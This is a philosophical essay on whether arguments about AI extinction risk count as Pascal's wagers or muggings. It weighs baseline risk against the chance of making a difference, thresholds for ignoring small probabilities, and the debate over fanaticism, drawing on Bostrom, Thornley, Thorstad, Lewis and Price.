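In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a Pascal's mugging that involves no magic. A mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny probability that an everyday act will affect it. Such effects are possible, so this mugger has better evidence than Bostrom's. But nobody can estimate the chance that buying a particular pint will save humanity, or show that it is larger than the chance that buying it will doom humanity.

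Most published estimates of AI risk are far larger than this. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, or roughly 1 in 260, is well within the range that Brennan considers manageable. People may still disagree over whether the right figure is 0.38% or 10%.

### How some common arguments do

| Argument | Survives any cut? | No support apart from the stake? | Cancelled by opposites? | Too small to estimate? |
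|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, so governments should require safety tests | No | No | Only partly | No |
| The chance of extinction is nonzero, so governments must stop AI | Yes | Yes, as stated | Possibly | No figure given |
| With 10⁴⁰ future lives at stake, any reduction in AI risk is worth its cost | Yes | Depends on the evidence for the reduction | Possibly | For minute reductions, yes |
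| Leben's argument against creating AI | Yes, down to his threshold | No | Yes, in his view | No |
| Balfour's mugger | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |

The argument for stopping AI because the chance of catastrophe is nonzero may be incomplete. If the speaker can add a probability estimate and reasons for it, the argument may then depend on how large the probability is. Someone who reads the argument in a newspaper should check for a longer version before calling it Pascalian.

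### Inferring a tiny probability from a huge stake

In March 2009, Yudkowsky named the habit of calling an argument a Pascal's Wager just because the stake is large. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* describes this habit in discussions of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. An advocate says cryonics could provide a thousand extra years of life. The listener reasons that such a large payoff would make the argument work even if the probability were tiny, concludes that the probability is tiny, and stops thinking about it.

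The mistake is to conclude that the probability is tiny because the argument would work even if it were. The risk to eight billion lives would justify a good deal of effort even if the probability of catastrophe were 0.1%, but that does not make 0.1% the right figure. Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's original argument failed because the probability of its payoff was tiny and opposite payoffs were just as likely. When people hear about a large payoff, they assume without checking that the argument has both problems.

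Yudkowsky is right about the inference, but his cryonics example supports it better than his opening one. The post begins with a lunchtime conversation in which he said that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh all finite mistakes. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's Wager. The question was reasonable even if the chance of an infinite future is substantial, because an infinite payoff outweighs any finite one at every positive probability. The cryonics example avoids this problem because a thousand years is a finite reward, so the case for cryonics weakens as the probability falls. His claim that cryonics has a significant chance of working still needs its own evidence.

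People also apply the label to their own work. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who put a risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 and conclude that they have fallen for Pascal's Wager by working on it. The post calls this a mistake. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 800,000. By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people had begun to use it for the feeling of being mugged by any charitable appeal with high stakes.

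Brennan makes the same complaint about AI with an everyday example. If a friend suggests going to the library because it gives away free ice cream one day a week, but she can't remember which day, nobody accuses her of chasing an infinitesimal chance of infinite ice cream. Brennan thinks most new technologies do have a Pascalian chance of causing extinction, and jokes that nobody writes articles asking whether malaria vaccines will create giant bloodthirsty mosquitoes.

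Brennan's post goes too far in saying that people should go ahead freely only with technologies they know for certain won't cause human extinction. Taken literally, this would prohibit malaria vaccines too, because nobody can be strictly certain that they won't cause extinction. It would also make the argument Pascalian, since any nonzero probability would justify restrictions. Brennan presumably means the ordinary certainty people have about vaccines, and the argument works if the reader can tell a 1% risk from a negligible one.

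### "Pascalian" as a complaint about evidence

Some critics who call AI risk Pascalian object to people changing laws or careers based on subjective beliefs with no track record, not to the probability being small. The comparison with Pascal fits this complaint too, because he asked people to change their lives over a question he thought reason could not decide. Telling such a critic that the probability is actually 10% doesn't help, because they object to where the 10% comes from.

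In its review of *Here Be Dragons*, Debunking Denialism complains both that the probabilities given for existential risks are extremely low and that evidence doesn't support them. It also points out that Pascal, too, treated the probability as unknown. That is a poor reason to think existential risks are improbable, but a better one to demand evidence before acting, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of governments.

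The complaint that a probability is untested is separate from the complaint that an argument is Pascalian. In January 1939 nobody had observed a nuclear chain reaction, so Fermi's 10% had no track record. But Szilard's case for precautions was not Pascalian, because it would have been much weaker if the chance had been one in a trillion. Conversely, astronomers might calculate from excellent data that an asteroid has a one in a trillion chance of hitting the Earth. Someone who wanted to spend a tenth of the world's income on deflecting it, because 10⁴⁰ future lives were at stake, would be making a Pascalian argument from a well-tested probability.

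It therefore helps to ask critics which complaint they are making. If they think the probability is tiny, they should explain why, and the other side can answer with estimates and the reasons for them. If they think the estimates are based on too little evidence, experiments on whether AI systems evade human control are more relevant than another survey. Critics with this second complaint may accept that the risk could be large but still want stronger evidence before supporting expensive restrictions.

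## Separating the risk of catastrophe from the chance of changing it

Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* bases its defense on high estimates of extinction risk. The philosopher Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this kind of answer uses the wrong probability. The risk of a catastrophe can be high even when a particular act has almost no chance of preventing it.

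### The coin toss

Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger says he can make the coin land heads, and will if you give him your wallet. You think the chance he is telling the truth is one in a bajillion. He reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

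The reply gives you no reason to pay. The 50% is the baseline risk, before anyone acts. Your decision should depend on the probability of making a difference, which is the amount by which handing over your wallet lowers that risk. If a bajillion is 10¹⁸, this is 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, because the coin would have landed heads half the time anyway. With 10¹⁹ people at stake, paying saves five of them in expectation. If hell were otherwise certain, paying would save ten, so even the highest possible baseline risk would only double the number saved.

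One reader of the post noted that the story works equally well if God is replaced by an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth. A stranger who offers to deflect the asteroid in return for your wallet is still a mugger, but a space agency with a tested rocket is not, even though the risk of impact is 50% in both cases.

No act can lower a risk by more than the baseline risk itself. If the probability of an AI catastrophe were one in a trillion, nobody could reduce it by more than that, and an expensive response would be justified only if the stakes were enormous. A high baseline risk removes this difficulty, but an act may still have a negligible effect on it.

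### One person's chance

Thornley does not conclude that people who work on AI safety have fallen for a Pascal's mugging, because he thinks the outcome is still open. He also thinks his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence someone who influences someone with power.

This argument is rather loose, because knowing someone is not the same as influencing them. Suppose each of the four steps has a 1 in 20 chance of working, and persuading the leader at the end has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction. The person at the start then has a 1 in 16 million chance of preventing extinction, or 500 expected lives saved among the eight billion people alive today. If each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the overall chance falls to 1 in 100 trillion, and the expected number of lives saved falls below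 0.0001. We can't tell from the number of steps alone which case is closer to the truth.

Another reader pointed out that Thornley's stranger either helps or does nothing, while someone who works on AI safety might make a catastrophe more likely. People in the field often think that some respected projects increase the danger, but they disagree about which ones. A person with a 60 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 40 in a million chance of causing one lowers the risk by only 20 in a million. If nobody can tell which chance is larger, having a lot of influence doesn't give someone a reason to use it.

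### What a society can do

Another reply to the post was that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what a country or the whole world should do. They assume that governments could greatly reduce the risk, and they aren't asking what one extra person would achieve.

In their exchange, the participants identified the missing premise: if the risk is high, whoever is considering acting has a good chance of averting it. They agreed that this is too doubtful to leave unstated for one person, but safe enough for a government.

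Even a government can't assume that its efforts would change the risk. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, has suggested that the AI safety problem may turn out not to need solving, to be fairly easy, to be a close call, or to be almost impossible. Extra work matters most if it is a close call. Someone who puts the risk at 99% because they think nobody can control a superintelligence should expect little from research on controlling it, though they might expect more from a ban on building it. By contrast, research might seem very useful to someone who puts the risk at 5% because they think the outcome depends on a few unsolved engineering problems.

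### An example with three probabilities

Some arguments also count the people who would live in the future if humanity survived. This adds a third probability, so the value of an act depends on:

- the baseline risk
- the probability of making a difference
- the probability that a vast future follows if humanity avoids the catastrophe

For extinction, the expected number of lives an act saves is

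probability of making a difference × (people alive now + probability of a vast future × people in that future).

The baseline risk does not appear in this formula, although it limits how large the probability of making a difference can be.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Every row uses a 10% baseline risk of extinction and a current population of eight billion. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last column assumes that 10⁴⁰ people will certainly live in the future if humanity survives.

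| Act | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Expected lives saved if future people count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national program lowers the risk from 10% to 9% | 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10³⁸ |
| One person spends a career on the problem | 50 in a million | 400,000 | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| An act has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing extinction | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00000000008 | 10²⁰ |

The program and the career are worthwhile even for someone who counts only people alive now, provided they don't cost too much. The last act is worthless to that person, but if future people count, the expected number of lives it saves is more than ten billion times the present population. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* uses the same numbers to show why this is hard to accept. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives has the same expected value as saving 10²⁰ lives for certain, but it seems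 wrong to treat the two as equivalent when making a decision.

The case for the career can also fail, as it should be able to if it isn't Pascalian. Suppose the career costs $5 million in salary and expenses, and a good health charity could save a life for every $5,000. Giving that money to the charity would save 1,000 people, so the career has to lower the risk of extinction by at least one in eight million to do as well. The table's estimate of 50 in a million is 400 times that. The career would still be the better choice if this estimate were 100 times too high, but not if it were 1,000 times too high.

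### Where the individual figure comes from

The estimate of about 50 in a million comes from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post that measures the impact of careers in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe. Under the assumptions of one of its models, expanding the field to an ideal size of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person lowering it by less than the one before. In a field of about 350 people, the next person would lower the risk by 49 in a million.

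In this model, the effect of an extra person is roughly inversely proportional to the number already working, so in a field ten times larger, one more person's effect would be about 5 in a million. A second model assumes that each newcomer contributes equally and gives 10 in a million. A third assumes that a tenth of the people do 90% of the useful work, which gives an average effect of 286 in a million but a median of only 31 in a million.

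The post warns that its models are "extremely naive and simple" and that they assume a risk from AI above 20%. The figure of 49 in a million therefore doesn't quite fit the table's 10% baseline. If the field could lower the risk by at most 10 points, the same model would give about 25 in a million. A bigger problem is that the model simply assumes the 20-point reduction. A skeptic who thinks the whole field will achieve nothing has no reason to accept any figure calculated by dividing up an assumed reduction.

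Even if the total is right, dividing it by the number of people overstates how much a newcomer would add. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* explains that halving the field from 1,000 people to 500 would probably cut its chance of success by much less than half. Suppose 1,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points and 500 would lower it by 8. The average reduction across all 1,000 is 100 in a million per person, but the second 500 people add only 40 in a million each.

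### Wiblin's comparison with voting and research

Wiblin thinks it is a mistake to dismiss AI safety research as a Pascal's mugging, because most people who do this research believe they have a small but real chance of affecting the outcome. He compares them with a voter who might decide an election, an extra researcher who might bring forward a cure for malaria, and an extra worker who might help stop an Ebola outbreak from becoming a pandemic.

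He gives the example of someone who sees a 10% chance of superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work would solve the safety problem. This person thinks a team of five could contribute a hundredth of that 30%. The team's chance of making the difference is then

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03%,

which is 60 in a million for each member. Nothing in the calculation depends on how many people will live in the future.

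Wiblin considered the team's contribution plausible because, when he wrote this, five people would have increased the total effort by 20%. In a field of 1,000, five more people would increase it by only 0.5%. If their contribution shrank in proportion, each member's share would fall to 1.5 in a million, or 12,000 expected lives. He says it is completely reasonable to find his numbers too optimistic, or to doubt that anyone can tell whether the work helps or harms. He wants critics to argue for those doubts instead of using the label "Pascal's mugging".

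The comparison with voting is a good argument against the view that a small chance of success is enough to make an act Pascalian, but elections are much better understood than AI safety. Officials count the votes, past results show how often elections are close, and a vote for one candidate can't accidentally go to the other. A vote can also matter without deciding the election, because the size of a majority affects what politicians do. Cancer research, another common comparison, produces useful advances every year, so a researcher can contribute without finding a complete cure.

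Voting also takes only an hour or so, whereas AI safety may take a whole career. One critic accepts the figure of 50 in a million but still finds such a career Pascalian, because he wouldn't devote his life to a religion on those odds, even for infinite bliss. Someone else replied that this is 1 in 20,000, and that people wouldn't normally call it Pascalian to buy a lottery ticket with those odds if the prize was large enough to justify the price. They agree on the size of the chance but disagree about how much a person should stake on it.

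### A small share in a large effort

Yudkowsky argues more generally that when many people contribute to an effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar or hour inevitably accounts for only a tiny fraction of the probability of success. He says this does not make the effort a Pascal's Wager. It would be one only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion. He also says he wouldn't take on a long-term project whose overall chance of saving the world was only 1 in 2,000.

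Suppose the national program in the table employs 10,000 people, each of whom lowers the risk by one in a million. Together they lower it by one percentage point. If they all decline the work because each thinks one in a million is too small to matter, they give up 80 million expected lives. Each person's share of the cost is as small as their share of the benefit, so if the program is a good use of money, the average person's share of it is too.

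This reasoning does not help the stranger in the alley. Ten thousand people could hand him their wallets, and he would be no more likely to control God's coin. Their contributions don't add up to a larger chance of success, because they all depend on the same improbable claim. The 10,000 people in the program might have a similar problem, for instance if they were all working on a method that could never control a superintelligence. An individual therefore has to consider both the chance that the whole effort succeeds and their own share in it.

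People can also confuse the chance that a whole effort prevents catastrophe with the chance that one donation does. Yudkowsky once defended a lecturer's calculation that multiplied an 80% chance of advanced AI, an 80% chance that it kills everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they manage. The result is 7.7%, which he considered no more Pascalian than founding an internet startup. A critic replied that a donor would need 30% confidence that humanity survives if a particular organization gets the money and dies if it doesn't. That much confidence seems far too high. The 7.7% is a reason for somebody to fund the work, but one donation accounts for only a small part of that chance.

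### Bostrom's billionths of a percent

Critics who call some arguments about existential risk Pascalian have a good example in Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He estimates that the future could contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if most minds run on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰. He then considers lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

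10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom describes the gain as a hundred billion times the value of a billion human lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. A reader who couldn't reproduce this figure asked about it in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed that Bostrom's own inputs give 10³⁰. His figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion. His conclusion is the same with either figure, so his argument hardly depends on the probability at all.

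In the same paper, Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Even with a baseline risk that high, the calculation is still Pascalian, because the tiny number in it is the reduction in risk. Among people alive today, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ saves less than one ten-billionth of a life in expectation, yet someone who takes the result literally should choose it over rescuing a billion people from certain death.

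Bostrom is more cautious than critics sometimes suggest. He writes that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, and adds in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems. He calls his principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb at best. But he still concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. Critics can fairly ask how much that conclusion depends on the astronomical numbers.

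Wiblin replies that this is neither the only nor the best reason to work on AI safety. He expects that Bostrom himself gives a collective effort better than a 1% chance of success, and he sees the calculation as a fallback for debates with people who think the work will almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky does think the value of future galaxies dwarfs that of people alive today, but he sees no need to pursue tiny probabilities when medium-sized ones are available. Both replies defend the work but not the calculation. A commenter told Wiblin that most of the arguments he hears for reducing existential risk are in Bostrom's style. People who hear that argument are entitled to answer it, and they can fairly call it "Pascalian".

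### Balfour's pint

The philosopher Dylan Balfour shows where such reasoning can lead in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the dialogue about buying a stranger a pint. The mugger gives Pascal's descendant extracts from Bostrom and Ord, which persuade him that ten quadrillion people (10¹⁶) could live on Earth in the next billion years. The mugger then claims that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time.

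Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the pint a one in a million chance of saving humanity, so his probability of making a difference is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway, which reduces the gain to 0.1 lives. The mugger counts about 20,000 days in an average life and says the pint is still worth 200 days, so Pascal pays for it. The correct figure is 2,000 days, a tenth of 20,000.

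The mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem with everything he does. Driving to one shop might lead him to crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader more impulsive, and he suggests treating the two risks as equal. The mugger replies that they are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the slightest difference should decide where Pascal buys his groceries.

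One way to resist the mugger is to apply his reasoning to other uses of the money. If £2 for a stranger's beer might save humanity from a plague, £2 for a real vaccine laboratory is more likely to do so. Pascal should therefore keep his money for the laboratory, even if he counts every future life. This gives him a reason to refuse the mugger, but he is still letting tiny probabilities determine how he spends his money.

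The pint is a much worse buy if Pascal counts only people alive now. A 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving eight billion people is worth 0.000008 lives. Giving the £2 to a charity that saves a life for every £4,000 would be worth 0.0005 lives, about 60 times as much. Pascal also wouldn't have to worry about his route to the shops, because its effect on human extinction would be trivial compared with the price of the groceries.

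### A high risk makes a vast future less likely

A commenter told Brennan that when critics call the probability small, they mean the probability of a vast future. The commenter added that a high risk of extinction makes that future even less likely. On this view, people who say the danger is great weaken the argument from future generations.

The philosopher David Thorstad works this out in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, getting through this century secures an average of five centuries, counting this one. If it is 0.1%, the average is 1,000. A given reduction in this century's risk is therefore worth 200 times as much to someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% as to someone who thinks it is 20%.

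This greatly reduces Bostrom's estimates. His most cautious version counts 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth and lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which saves 100 million lives in expectation. Reaching 10¹⁶ lives would take ten million centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, the probability of lasting that long is a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros. The expected future is five centuries, which Thorstad, on the blog Practical Ethics, calls "nothing to sneeze at, but not yet astronomical". If each century contains ten billion lives, five centuries contain 50 billion, and the same reduction in risk saves 500 lives instead of 100 million.

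More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. In one of Thorstad's models, a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today, and lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 4.5 times the value of the present century. If every century instead had the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in this and all future centuries would gain only five ninths of one century's value.

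The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to manage it. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, lowering this century's risk to 18% is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same reduction is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, 0.1. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with one who faces it each day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving, and so has good reason to protect a long future. The second has almost no chance of surviving the year and should probably concentrate on enjoying the time left.

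Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far and so soon. He finds that appeals to humanity's growing wisdom lack detail. He gives more weight to an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of existential risk, while the people most worried about that risk attribute it to new technology.

He explicitly leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This gap matters for AI, because a person can consistently believe both that AI is very dangerous this century and that humanity will be safe for a long time if it gets AI right. They still need reasons to think that such an AI would keep the risk low for thousands of centuries. The case for the national program in the example does not depend on this, because the 80 million lives it would save in expectation are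 those of people already alive.

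## Deciding when a small probability may be ignored

Even if a speaker who calls the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero" means that it is small, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million, that doesn't mean anyone may ignore it. Airlines, governments and voters routinely take probabilities of that size into account.

### Risks of one in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis suggests not calling a risk Pascalian if its probability is one in a million or more. He considers this threshold very conservative, because people routinely spend money to reduce risks between one in a thousand and one in a million and regard doing so as ordinary prudence. He does not claim that people may ignore every risk below the threshold, although one in ten billion seems reasonably Pascalian to him.

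His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so he puts the chance of a failure on a typical flight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners can fly and land after losing an engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one in a briefing before each takeoff. The chance that a flight ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure is below one in a million. A pilot who skipped one briefing would almost certainly land safely, but nobody thinks pilots who prepare have fallen for a Pascal's mugging.

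In voting, the chances can be smaller still. Lewis cites an estimate that a voter's chance of deciding an election with N voters is between 1/N and 10/N. At 5/N, the chance in an election with 20 million voters is one in four million. If the better party would benefit each of 30 million residents by $500, a single vote for it has an expected value of $3,750 to the residents as a whole. In a country twice as large, the chance would halve and the number of beneficiaries would double, so the vote would be worth the same. Ignoring chances below one in a million would mean treating a vote as worthless in large countries but not in small ones, even though its expected value is the same in both.

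Astronomers also search for asteroids that could wipe out humanity, and space agencies have tested ways to deflect them. Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. At the higher probability, 8,000 people alive today would be expected to die per century, or 80 a year. A program that cost $200 million a year and removed the whole risk would then cost $2.5 million per life saved. At the lower probability, it would cost $25 million. The US Department of Transportation values a life at more than $10 million when assessing safety measures, so by that standard the program would be worth its cost at the higher probability but not at the lower. Either way, the decision depends on comparing costs and benefits. Lewis accepts that airlines may spend too much on safety, but says the problem would then be that the costs exceed the benefits.

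Common practice is weaker evidence than these examples suggest, because people also ignore much larger risks. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson calls this clearly foolish. Lewis's best examples come from institutions that employ safety experts, and those institutions exist partly because individuals handle small probabilities badly.

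Nobody in this debate defends ignoring risks of 1% or 10%. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* criticizes people for dismissing even a 10% risk as a Pascal's Wager, which it compares to accepting Russian roulette if the gun has more than ten chambers. The post advises anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 on these grounds to reconsider.

Lewis's threshold also needs a time period. He estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did this once a day for 70 years would have roughly an 18% chance of injury, yet a rule of ignoring anything below 1 in 100,000 would permit every crossing. Lewis therefore revises his threshold to one in a million, under at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk.

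### "Big bang, low bar"

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, wrote the paper after a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss a danger of that size.

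His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that a launch would be too dangerous. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

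NASA's management told the commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per mission. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th mission. Over 25 missions, the engineers' estimate implies a 22% chance of losing a shuttle, almost 900 times the 0.025% implied by management's figure. It makes sense to check an estimate of 1 in 100,000 before deciding whether a risk that small can be ignored.

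For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a safer standard. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

The bound is hard to apply because it is unclear what in AI development corresponds to a flight. If each release of a new AI model counts as a flight, and companies release 50 powerful models a year, the bound permits a 0.05% risk of extinction per century. If the bound applies to the whole century instead, the permitted risk is 5,000 times smaller.

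It is also far more lenient than airline safety in terms of expected deaths. A plane carrying 150 people with a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash has an expected toll of 0.000015 deaths. Extinction would have the same expected toll at a probability of about 1 in 500 trillion. Nobody could show that an important new technology met that standard, since the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be much larger.

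Price calls it a reasonable objection that his principle would forbid almost everything if the feared disaster were big enough. He says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, but that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present because the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny.

That answer works for anyone who puts the risk at 10%, or even at the superforecasters' 0.38%. But a 10% risk of extinction would exceed even a high threshold, so the answer doesn't justify a low one. It also doesn't help someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, and appealing to experts won't settle the matter because, as Price admits, they disagree.

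A better defense is that people can take a risk into account without forbidding whatever causes it. Under Price's principle, people should monitor unlikely disasters, which usually takes little effort. The Thiokol engineers, for example, wanted to delay a launch until the weather was warmer, not to end the shuttle program.

For precautions that cost more, the break-even probability is

cost of the precaution / (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss).

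The risk needed to justify a precaution is lower when the possible catastrophe is larger, and higher when the precaution itself does more harm. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction for the eight billion people now alive. If it does as much harm as 8,000 deaths, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 2 in a million. If it does as much harm as 80 million deaths, perhaps by delaying medical advances, the risk has to be above 2%.

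Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Courts require strong evidence because acting on a false alarm does serious harm. Price is right that wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be an enormous mistake, but anyone who proposes drastic restrictions still has to weigh the harm those restrictions would do if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

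### Expected value without a limit

Break-even calculations like these seem sensible until the stakes become astronomical. Wilkinson imagines a donor deciding which of two charities to give $2,000. One would distribute bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, and the donation would have a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist. To maximize expected value, the donor should fund the positronium research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

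Fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, is the view that for any probability above zero and any certain good, there is some finite prize large enough that a gamble on it is better than the certain good. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, includes a version for bad outcomes, which is the one that matters for catastrophes. It holds that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some much greater disaster is worse. A fanatic would therefore accept the certainty of a war to avoid a tiny risk of a large enough catastrophe.

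*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows how badly pursuing a tiny chance of a huge prize can go. Satan offers to flip a coin for Pascal. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for 50 years. He will repeat the offer every 50 years. The coin is so biased that even after 20 million flips, the chance of getting a single head is one in a number too large to write out. Pascal accepts each time because the prize is large enough to outweigh even those odds, and humanity suffers for a billion years with practically no chance of the prize.

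Fanaticism is surprisingly difficult to avoid, even if it seems absurd. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten while cutting the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a less than one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

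The probability falls to 10% after about 2,300 trades, to 1% after 4,600 and to one in a million after 13,800. None of these points gives a special reason to stop. Stopping at any point means turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Never stopping is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. The only other alternative is to say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series is not, which means denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

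Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of producing a winning ticket, and if it does, a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is clearly an improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. A timid person who prefers the original raffle, because 10% is higher than 9.9%, has to say which of the changes made things worse.

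One timid view is that value has a ceiling, so extra lives add less and less to the total. The value of helping people then depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. If billions of happy civilizations had existed in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty here might have almost no value. That seems wrong, since those civilizations have nothing to do with the people in need.

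This last argument assumes that faraway events nobody can affect should make no difference to a choice. Kosonen explains in her thesis that this assumption conflicts with another attractive principle, that a gamble gets better if its outcomes improve and its probabilities stay the same. She quotes Russell as saying that the conflict looks like "very bad news" for the assumption. Wilkinson has since defended a version of the argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The dispute is still open, but it gives reason to doubt that only careless people end up as fanatics.

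### Ignoring everything below a threshold

A simpler way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century, and others have since suggested where to draw the line:

| Author | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying in a day, which reasonable people usually ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying in a day, which keeps nobody awake |
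| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal choice, within reason |

Buffon's reason is less reassuring over a longer period. A man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, and he might well want life insurance.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximizing expected value makes sense for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, but that people live only once and won't live long enough for a tiny chance to come through. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason in decisions about one's own life, but not in moral decisions, because many people make those, and if they all take good long shots, some of the long shots will succeed. This reply is less convincing for extinction, which can happen only once.

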